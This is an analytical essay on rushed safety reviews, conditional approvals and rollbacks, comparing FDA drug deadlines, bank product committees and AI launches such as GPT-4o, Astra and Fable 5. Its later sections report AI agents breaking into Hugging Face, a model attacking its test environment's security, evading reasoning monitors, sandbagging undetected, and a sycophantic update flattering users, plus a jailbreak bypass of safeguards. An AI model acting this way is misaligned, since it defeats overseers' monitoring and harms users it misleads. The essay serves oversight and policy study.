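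A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the tests took one week. He said this was enough to complete them, although the timing had been "squeezed". He had warned leaders in April that time would be short, and they agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests for weeks and had human evaluators ready in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also told the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

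The member of the preparedness team said the team's view afterwards was "Let's not do it again." OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and had committed to allowing more time in future.

The two sides agree that the date came first and that the tests took a week, and disagree only about whether a week was enough. Many of the dismayed employees still expected the model to pass, and nobody in the article claimed that the tests had missed a danger. Other criticism from that time is less specific. Jan Leike, who had led a separate safety team, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, spoke of safety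 work rushed to meet a shipping date, but he had left in February, before the GPT-4o tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 external red-teamers tested GPT-4o from early March to late June, so their work began before the launch and ended after it. They were given versions at different stages of training, with safeguards of varying maturity, so some of their findings concern versions that the public never used. OpenAI published the card on 8 August, almost three months after the launch.

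The squeezed week mattered because OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to release a model only if the model scored "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. A higher score in the last days would have blocked the new version. The fallback plan made that outcome easier to accept, because the company would still have had something to launch.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models much further. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they now got "just days" for evaluations that normally take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week for the newer models. One current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, called this "reckless".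 The news site linked the change to competition from Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

The sources were anonymous, and models may have been tested beyond the days given to outside testers. Part of the fall in testing time could reflect better tools. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of the same month starts with automated tests, which can do in hours what once took people weeks. However, these tests only cover dangers that somebody has already thought of. According to TechBriefly, testers found some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities only after two months, so a one-week test would probably have missed them.

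OpenAI delayed the release of Astra on 7 August 2026 over concern that hackers could use the model to get past human defenders, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The extra weeks seem to have mattered, because further evaluations led OpenAI to place the model at its Critical threshold. But the delay came less than a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when a postponement was easy to defend in public, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats launch dates in quieter times.

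Testing can also lose time because the tests themselves are dangerous. After disclosing breaches of its own on 30 July, Anthropic said it had stopped testing its AI on cybersecurity problems. Stopping was reasonable, but a firm that stops must also postpone any launch that depends on the results. Otherwise its reviewers will have no evidence about the ability that worries them most.

A developer that delays a launch risks a rival releasing first, because developers' leads are usually short. A stock-market listing can add to the pressure, since a company that has given investors a date has to explain why it moved. A listing may also help reviewers a little, because the company's lawyers will not want to promise a date that its safety staff doubt. The rise in Anthropic's shares after it announced its training delay doesn't show how investors would react to a delay that cost revenue.

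### What drug approvals show about deadlines

The closest quantitative evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs may go on sale. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency agreed to decide on standard applications within 12 months and urgent ones within six. Congress shortened the standard period to 10 months in 1997. The FDA is not legally required to meet these deadlines, but fees provided about half of its budget for reviewing new drugs in 2008, and Congress considered how well it had met the deadlines when renewing the fees.

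Daniel Carpenter of Harvard, with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared the dates of FDA drug approvals with later safety problems. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that from 1993 to 2004 a drug was 2.7 times as likely to win approval in the two months before its deadline as in the two months after. Drugs approved just before the deadline were three times as likely to leave the market later and two to seven times as likely to receive a "black box" warning, the FDA's most severe label. The researchers found no sign that these drugs were riskier to begin with.

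The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Its deputy director for drugs objected that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In Carpenter's data, fewer than a third were, so the two sides apparently classified the same approvals differently. In July 2008 Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, said the FDA had missed many too, and published corrected figures with his raw data. The table gives the original figures from KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* and the corrected ones from KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

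| | Severe safety problems, approved near the deadline | Severe safety problems, all other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Original, March 2008 | 14% of 97 drugs | 3% of 216 drugs |
| Corrected, July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The correction reduces the ratio to three, from almost five. The corrected rates mean about 13 problem drugs near the deadline and 11 among the rest. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap in rates, but it would shrink to 12% versus 6% if three of the 13 drugs belonged in the other group.

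A larger follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, strengthened the case. It first showed that the deadlines changed when drugs were approved. For urgent drugs under the six-month deadline, the approval rate in the sixth month was eight times the rate in the fourth and nearly twelve times the rate in the eighth. There was no such peak before Congress introduced the deadlines, and when Congress moved the standard deadline from 12 months to 10, the peak moved too.

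They then looked at 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. For drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, the odds of a new black box warning were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high. Safety alerts were also more common. The link with the discontinuation of some versions of a drug, such as a particular tablet strength, was not statistically significant.

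The evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on timing because drugs were not assigned to deadlines at random. Difficult applications may take longer and so reach the deadline more often. The researchers controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and urgency, and the company's experience, but reviewers may notice difficulties that these variables don't measure. The researchers suspect that the damage happens in the final stage, when the FDA should be discussing warnings and ways to manage the risk. In a bank or an AI company, the corresponding work is setting conditions and limits on use, which also comes last.

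People also hurry to meet dates that nobody has imposed. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that 15% of American drug approvals came in December, compared with the 8% an even spread would give. In its sample from Europe and Asia, the December share was 21%. Approvals also rose in the week before the Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea, but not in the United States or the EU. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported side effects, including deaths, and the pattern was worse in Decembers that followed a slow year. The paper estimates very roughly that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year.

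They add that they could not measure how many patients benefited from getting drugs sooner, so a regulator that is normally too cautious might do better when it hurries. They also point to two studies, from 2008 and 2017, that challenge the link between formal deadlines and safety problems. On balance, a harmful effect is likely, but its size is uncertain.

A launch date could distort a company's review more than these deadlines distort the FDA's. The FDA earns nothing from a drug's sales, and Carpenter thinks it mainly fears criticism from investors, analysts and patient groups. A chief executive faces similar critics and also loses revenue when a launch is delayed. The FDA's clock starts only when a company submits its application, so a drug company that finishes its trials late doesn't cut into the reviewers' time, whereas earlier delays could cut into the time GPT-4o's testers had.

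### Ways to protect the time, and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to announce a date only after sign-off. Suppose a bank needs three weeks after approval to print documents and brief its sales staff. The illustrative five-year note earns €4 million in first-year fees, so three weeks without sales cost at most about €230,000. A badly working hedge costs €16 million, so the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that loss by about 1.5 percentage points. An AI developer loses more by waiting, because a rival may launch first and partners need notice to adapt their own products. Staff will still form their own expectations about the date, and the December approvals suggest that these can hurry people too.

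A fixed minimum test period stops development overruns from cutting into testing time, but it mostly delays harmless products. A developer that ships an update every two weeks cannot hold each one for four, so it would need a shorter period for small changes. Product teams would then try to have their changes classed as small. A minimum also tends to become the standard plan, even for a model that needs twice as long. Setting the minimum in tester-hours as well as weeks is better, since one tester works only 150 hours in four weeks.

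Restarting the clock when the model changes deals with a different problem, which is that testers may spend their time on a version that nobody releases. But restarts can make testing much longer. Suppose testing takes four weeks without changes, and each week there is a 20% chance of a change that restarts it. Testing then takes 7.2 weeks on average, compared with 4.6 weeks if the chance is 5% and 30 weeks if it is 50%. Developers would have a strong reason to finish a model before handing it over, which is useful, but also a reason to leave small flaws unfixed. A minor repair should therefore restart only the tests it could affect.

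Carpenter would rather give the FDA more staff than stricter deadlines. In the earlier example, 600 hours at an invented rate of €100 cost €60,000 whether four testers work for four weeks or 16 work for one, but finding 12 more qualified people at short notice is difficult. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals evenly over time, or sending some products approved in busy periods to a second review before the final go-ahead. A bank could do this with its December approvals, although some sound products would then miss the first weeks of the new year.

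| Remedy | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the date only after sign-off | Idle weeks between approval and sale | Staff rush to meet an unofficial date |
| Minimum test period | Harmless updates wait too | The clock starts on an unfinished product |
| Clock that restarts after changes | Testing may take far longer than planned | Developers leave small flaws in place |
| More testers | Salaries, and a standing pool of experts | No time to repair what they find |
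| Second review of products approved in a rush | Some good products wait twice | The same tired staff do both reviews |
| Tested fallback version | Upkeep of two versions | The firm has already advertised the new one |

A fallback version is probably the least disruptive option for an AI developer, because the reviewer can refuse the new model without cancelling the launch. OpenAI's team had a fallback in 2024 even though it had almost no time. But this only works if the older version is good enough to sell and the announcement promises nothing that only the new model can do. A bank launching its first product of a kind has no older version to offer, so it needs a minimum test period. The risk function should decide when that period starts, because a sponsor who is running late has an incentive to call the product finished before it is.

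## Conditional approvals, waivers and deferred safety work

A committee that faces a fixed launch date and an unfinished review can approve the launch and leave part of the work for later. The firm may then treat the missing work as a task with a deadline, an accepted exception, or something its rules no longer require.

### Four outcomes short of a clean yes

Suppose a bank's policy requires finance to check the value of the example five-year note every day against a price from outside the bank. Two weeks before the first sale, no outside firm has agreed to supply one. The committee has four alternatives to refusing approval.

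| Outcome | Decision on the note | Missing at the first sale | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition before launch | No sales until an outside firm supplies prices | Nothing | This note |
| Condition with a later date | Sales start, and prices must arrive by 30 September | Outside prices, for now | This note |
| Waiver | Sales start without outside prices, and the committee records why | Outside prices, while the waiver lasts | This note |
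| Change to the requirement | The policy no longer asks for outside prices on notes below a certain size | Nothing, on paper | Every small note from now on |

Unless the committee requires an outside price before launch, clients buy a note whose value nobody outside the bank has checked. After launch, somebody may notice that the desk has missed the deadline for a dated condition, but a waiver has no deadline unless the committee gives it an end date. Once the bank has changed its policy, an auditor who counts exceptions will find none.

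A manager who dislikes a long list of exceptions therefore has a reason to change the rules, and sometimes he is right to. If the committee has given 20 small notes the same waiver without trouble, the requirement is probably too strict for small notes, and if it stays, staff will learn to treat waivers as routine. But the bank should decide whether to change it when no product's approval depends on the decision.

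A condition can also turn into a waiver without anyone deciding to waive it. If 30 September passes without a price and the desk keeps selling, the bank is ignoring its own requirement and nobody has signed to accept the risk.

### How a bank keeps track of its conditions

A bank should write each condition so that a stranger could tell whether staff have met it. "Finance should look at the valuation" fails that test. A better condition would require the head of valuation control to compare the desk's price with quotes from two dealers on ten trading days, and to show by 31 March that the gaps stay below 1%. Risk staff, not the sponsor, then check the evidence and close the condition.

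Naming an owner does not help much if the owner loses nothing by being late. In the first section's example, finance staff have other work and no particular reason to test the note first. The committee capped sales at €50 million until finance tests its method, so the desk has a reason to chase finance.

The bank must also decide in advance what happens if a deadline passes before a condition is met. If sales stop automatically, the desk has to ask for an extension and explain the delay, whereas if the system only sends a reminder, risk staff have to ask for a stop, by which time the note may have sold for months without visible harm. The committee that set the condition should decide on any extension. Repeated requests should go to a higher level, since a condition that needs extending twice was probably unrealistic or is being neglected.

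The bank has to go on valuing the notes it has sold even if it stops selling more. The EBA's draft guidelines expect a bank to have adequate resources from the start, so it would need a reliable way to value the note before launch, while an automated report for management could arrive a month late.

Cases involving a product committee's own conditions rarely become public, but supervisors also set conditions, and banks leave those unmet. In October 2020 the OCC fined Citibank $400 million over long-standing weaknesses in its risk management and data, and ordered it to correct them. In July 2024 the OCC and the Federal Reserve fined the group about $136 million more for making too little progress. Repairing a whole bank's data is a far larger job than testing one valuation method, but the work fell behind schedule even with a legal order and two supervisors overseeing it.

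### Promised studies under accelerated drug approval

Drug regulation has better figures on postponed work. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant "accelerated approval" to a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, if the company agrees to study afterwards whether patients benefit. This works like a conditional approval with a later due date.

In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had unfinished confirmatory studies. In 35 of those 104, about a third, at least one study had passed its original completion date, in a few cases by more than five years. These figures don't show how many of the closed cases had also run late, so the share of late studies over the programme's whole life may be higher or lower.

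The companies had little reason to hurry, because a company earns money from the drug while the study runs and may lose the right to sell it when the study ends. Patients are also harder to recruit once they can get the drug without joining a study in which they might receive something else.

Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA may now require a company to have the study under way before approval, and must set the study's terms, including a target date, by the day of approval. Companies must report progress about every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug if the company does not pursue the study diligently. A bank or an AI developer could easily copy the requirement to start early, because it makes sponsors begin the work while they still need sign-off.

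### Forty-eight conditions a year

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm launches 12 products a year and attaches four conditions to each approval, for a total of 48 conditions a year. If staff close 60% of them on time, about 19 run late each year. If nobody goes back to the late ones, about 58 are still open after three years.

Now suppose the firm bars each launch until staff have closed every condition from the one before. It plans launches a month apart, conditions are due a month after launch, and a late condition takes one more month to close. If each condition still has a 60% chance of closing on time, independently of the others, all four close on time in 13% of cases (0.6⁴). In the other 87%, the next launch slips by a month. The average gap between launches is then 1.87 months, so the firm manages about 6.4 launches a year.

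| Arrangement | Conditions closed on time | Launches a year | Late conditions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bar | 60% | 12 | 19 |
| Bar, staff work as before | 60% | 6.4 | 10 |
| Bar, staff work faster | 90% | 8.9 | 4 |
| Bar, almost no delays | 97% | 10.8 | 1 |

Under the bar, the firm never has more than four conditions open, however badly staff perform. Sponsors who would lose nearly half their launches will also assign people to close conditions. But even a diligent firm, whose staff close 90% of conditions on time, loses a quarter of its launches. A firm would probably apply the bar only to its most important conditions, or only to launches by the same team.

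The bar also changes what reviewers ask for. A reviewer who knows that a fourth condition could hold up the next product may leave it out or make it easy to meet. An AI developer needs an exception to the bar for urgent repairs, since blocking a security fix would leave users on the weaker version.

The Federal Reserve applied a cruder version of this idea to Wells Fargo. In February 2018, after the bank's staff had opened accounts without customers' consent, the Fed barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it had repaired its governance and controls. The Fed lifted the cap in June 2025. A strong incentive evidently doesn't guarantee quick repairs, but the cap kept the bank from growing for seven years while the Fed considered its controls inadequate.

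### GPT-6 Astra and the missing standard

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra included both kinds of condition and a requirement that the company had not finished writing. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. It had not specified any, and expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level.

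On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the controls that OpenAI then introduced, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, encryption, and monitors that read the model's written reasoning and can interrupt its work. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these controls and allowed the rest to continue.

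OpenAI was already tightening its research environment because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by scored trial and error) for its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of Astra work that staff had not yet moved to the new environments. Staff were moving safety research first. When the monitors raised a top-priority alert, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered.

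These pre-launch conditions were well designed because each workload stayed stopped until it met the standard, so the delay fell on the teams that could end it. The drug companies, by contrast, could keep selling their products while their studies were unfinished.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical level on 1 September. In the same post, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the model's cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, modelled on the July breach, gave each model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra never did.

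These are real improvements, but a model that fails 8.5% of such tests still needs other layers of protection, which OpenAI runs. The second result may also overstate Astra's performance, because a model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledged in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after the launch that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

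The release began on 3 September with restrictions on use. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced security tasks such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. A small group of testers could use the model for such work, and defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI said this was more friction than it ultimately intended and that it would keep adjusting the safeguards. It did not publish what evidence it would need before loosening them. A bank committee should demand such evidence before it raises a sales cap.

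OpenAI released Astra although its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model is harder to monitor than Sol, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that these results come mostly from tests in which staff had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. That is a reasonable argument for release, but monitoring was one of the controls that OpenAI had added in August because of Astra's abilities, and the company did not publish a minimum for how well it must work. By 1 December it was proposing a minimum for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας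 για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass a set level of capability, and that the criteria for the lowest level should focus on how well people can monitor the models.

### Whether Astra got a waiver

Campaigners at Not For Private Gain argued in September that OpenAI's measures for Astra were "being improvised at the moment of need" instead of coming from an existing standard. They noted that OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year but had left it unchanged for 17 months. They credited the company with recognising the problem in August, but objected that it was rewriting its rules only after a serious incident.

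The framework's wording gives OpenAI a partial defence. It requires OpenAI to specify safeguards for a Critical model but does not require it to do so in the framework itself, and the August posts specify some. OpenAI had only "expected" to update the framework first. On that reading it met the requirement, though outsiders can't easily judge whether a list of controls amounts to a Critical standard when nobody had described such a standard before.

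Even OpenAI's written standard for the lower level, High, gives little to check safeguards against. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that "sufficiently minimize" could describe the right safeguards for any dangerous model, so it "doesn't really say anything". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the same revision as making the phrase more demanding. The framework includes examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but OpenAI says they are not a definitive checklist.

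OpenAI recorded no waiver because its position is that Astra met its requirements. The decision most resembles a change to the requirement, made while the launch was pending, with a promise to write the new rule down later. The danger is that staff who already know what a model can do and which safeguards they have will tend to write a standard that fits both. This doesn't mean the safeguards were inadequate, and a standard written in 2025 might have required the wrong ones.

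OpenAI promised on 18 August to revise its Preparedness Framework but gave no public due date. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company said it was building towards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, and was still working on a framework for them. In its November post, OpenAI listed safety cases among its new processes and said that it now trained frontier models without live internet access and was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The revised Preparedness Framework had apparently still not appeared by the end of that month, although OpenAI continued to cite the existing one as requiring it to slow or stop systems it cannot safeguard.

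In the meantime OpenAI kept building on Astra. On 22 September it added an appendix to the system card on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later it added one on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. A rule barring the next launch until OpenAI had written the standard for Critical models would have delayed all three. That might have been excessive for the two models, depending on what they can do, but it seems sensible for an agent that runs Astra around the clock, because under OpenAI's framework long unattended work can make a dangerous ability worse. OpenAI could reply that the safeguards were already running and that a written standard doesn't stop attacks. But without one, neither its own reviewers nor outsiders can say when those safeguards have fallen short.

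### When a rival's release changes the requirement

OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

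Strict safeguards on one model achieve less if attackers can simply use another, but several developers can use this argument at once to justify weakening theirs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's unprotected model creates a 4% yearly chance of a catastrophe. Five other developers each add 0.1 percentage points with full safeguards, or 0.5 with weaker ones. Each can say that weakening its safeguards adds only 0.4 points, a tenth of the risk from the rival's model. If all five do it, the total rises from about 4.5% to about 6.5%.

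The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's limits the damage, but that minimum falls whenever another developer releases a model with even weaker protection. The requirement to announce the change is more useful because it makes an adjustment resemble a recorded waiver. OpenAI may also find the clause hard to use, because it says it does not know whether other labs work to comparable standards.

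OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra. But when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether any model's safeguards suffice, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other things. A careless release by a rival could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards without triggering the duty to announce an adjustment.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

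Anthropic publicly made a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which since 2023 had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. The version it adopted in February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stop alone, the ones with the weakest protections set the pace. It committed instead to publishing safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

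Anthropic's exception goes further than OpenAI's clause, which applies only after a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's requires only that competitors be close behind, which by Amodei's own account they usually are. The main objection is that a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close, because a company that is far ahead gives up much less by waiting.

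Still, if Anthropic's managers no longer intended to keep the pledge, it was better to withdraw it publicly, with reasons, than to break it during a launch. The company also continued to delay its own work, as its November decisions on training and general releases showed. But an employee who thinks the chief executive is ending such a delay too early can no longer point to a written commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do.

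## Reviewing and withdrawing a product after launch

Reviewers approve a product for the use they expect, so it can meet every condition at launch and become riskier afterwards. The bank with the five-year note planned to sell €200 million to savers who had held shares before, but sales could reach €500 million, or an online broker could start offering the note to beginners. People can also start using an AI model differently even when the developer does nothing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier.

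### What banks check after launch

The committee in the first section's example agreed to review the note again after six months. By then control staff can compare the desk's forecasts with its hedging costs, count booking errors and see who bought the note. Some regulators expect banks to plan for this. The Central Bank of Bahrain (2020) added a rule telling banks to consider changes to risk limits, and the metrics for monitoring a product, when they approve it. Its older provision, *Notification to the Agency on introduction of new or expanded customer products*, requires full commercial banks to report on such products every six months. SAMA's *Products and Services Policy Requirements* asks Saudi banks to assess risks over a product's whole life and keep monitoring its performance.

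Sales of a product can exceed what the bank approved long before a six-month review, so the bank also needs a volume limit that triggers a new approval. The new review should start when the sales left under the limit would last only as long as the review takes, at the current pace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the desk may sell €200 million and a review takes four weeks. If the desk sells €10 million a week, the review should start when sales reach €160 million. If sales speed up to €20 million a week, it should start at €120 million. Sales must still stop at €200 million if the committee hasn't decided, because otherwise the desk has no reason to hurry the review along.

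Approvals can also become outdated when nobody uses them, and the OCC counts a product that returns after a substantial period as new. Under the *New Product Approval Policy* (2023) of Ujjivan Small Finance Bank in India, the approval committee reviews products that staff have not rolled out within 30 days of approval. If a product stops selling, a bank could let its approval lapse after, say, 12 months without a sale. The desk would then check that the valuation model still works, that other firms still offer the hedge and that somebody at the bank still understands the product. If so, a short confirmation would be enough to restart sales.

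### How a flattering update got through OpenAI's review

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger.

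OpenAI trains such updates partly by scoring the model's answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI did test the combined model, but it missed the problem because none of the tests it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy.

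The update did well on the standard tests. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old version. The trial users seemed to like the update, but this was weaker evidence than it appeared, because thumbs-up ratings had helped train the update and were also one of the measures in the trial. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good for people.

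Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their impressions were OpenAI's only grounds for holding back the update, and it launched because the user data was positive. It later called this "the wrong call". In its two accounts, OpenAI doesn't name the person who decided or say whether the testers could raise their doubts with anyone more senior.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Staff monitored the update for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, taking about 24 hours to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and blamed the flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback.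 Willison (2025), a software developer, called this account "relatively thin" but compared the fuller one, published on 2 May, to a good report on a system outage.

OpenAI then changed its approval rules. Previously, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and it used its tests for deception and hallucination (inventing facts) mainly to track progress. OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions, and even if the user trial looked good. It also added sycophancy tests to the launch process, planned an early-testing phase for volunteers, and promised to explain the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

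The promise to act on testers' impressions matters most, because a new problem usually has no test yet. But OpenAI did not explain how strong an impression must be before it acts, or who decides when testers and data disagree. A simple rule would be to keep the update in the small trial until somebody explains the disagreement. Like any small trial, the volunteer phase helps less with rare harms.

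### A threshold for stopping a rollout

OpenAI finished rolling out the update before it began its two days of monitoring. A developer that releases an update in stages and monitors each stage can find a fault while few people are exposed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1.2 billion people use a model every week and an update seriously harms one user in a million each week. The developer should expect 12 cases a week if 1% of users have the update, and 1,200 if everyone has it. If the developer releases the update to everyone and takes four days to withdraw it, the expected total is nearly 700.

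The threshold for stopping should be below 12 cases, because 12 is an average and a harmful update would produce fewer than that in almost half of all first weeks. The developer also has to allow for harm that would happen anyway. If the old version harms one user in four million, 12 million users would produce three cases a week, so the threshold must be between three and 12.

If cases occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of seeing k cases when λ are expected is e^(−λ)λ^k/k!. Setting the chance for λ = 3 equal to the chance for λ = 12 and solving for k gives

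k = (12 − 3) / ln(12/3) ≈ 6.5.

Seven is therefore the smallest number of first-week cases that is more likely under the harmful rate than under the old one, so the developer should stop the rollout at the seventh case that week.

| Stop at | Harmful update continues | Update no worse than the old version is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cases | 1% | 18% |
| 7 cases | 5% | 3% |
| 12 cases | 46% | Less than 0.1% |

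A lower threshold makes sense if the harm is severe and pausing causes little disruption. Detecting smaller increases in harm requires a larger stage. If an update only doubles the old rate, it produces six cases on average at 1% exposure, and the rollout continues 61% of the time. At 10% exposure, the old rate gives 30 cases on average and the doubled rate gives 60. The same calculation then sets the threshold at 44 cases, which would catch the doubling about 99% of the time.

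All this assumes that the developer hears of every case. If it hears of only one in four, the harmful update produces three known cases in the first week, and a threshold of seven would stop it only 3% of the time. The developer could then stay at 1% for four weeks or raise exposure to 4% for one week. Either way, the update would harm 48 people before the developer learned of 12 cases, the number it would have learned of in the first week with full reporting. Detection is therefore worth improving before launch. For harm that takes months to develop, such as emotional dependence, a group of users should stay on the old version for longer.

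The developer should set the threshold for stopping the rollout before it begins, while nobody is under pressure to defend the launch. Monitoring staff should be able to stop the rollout without asking the sponsor, but restarting it should require both to agree.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

When a harm is so severe that even one case is too many, a developer cannot wait for cases to accumulate. It may have to act on a single report that somebody has got around its safeguards. The US government acted on such a report about Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, before the company did.

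Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A source close to the company told Axios that it had given the government the date several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had bypassed some of the safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials. The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat.

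Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then imposed export controls. From 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States or on its own staff. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply by disabling both models for all customers, since it could not reliably check nationality.

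The government's reasons are less clear. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. At a congressional hearing covered by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it and said the law did not require them to. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks blamed Anthropic for refusing to fix the bypass or withdraw the model.

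Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion and had given Moussouris the report, but other researchers could repeat the comparison. On the public evidence, the bypass was a weak reason for cutting off every user. Officials may have had other information. Nolan cites a Semafor report that they suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but that it was unclear what evidence they had.

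On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

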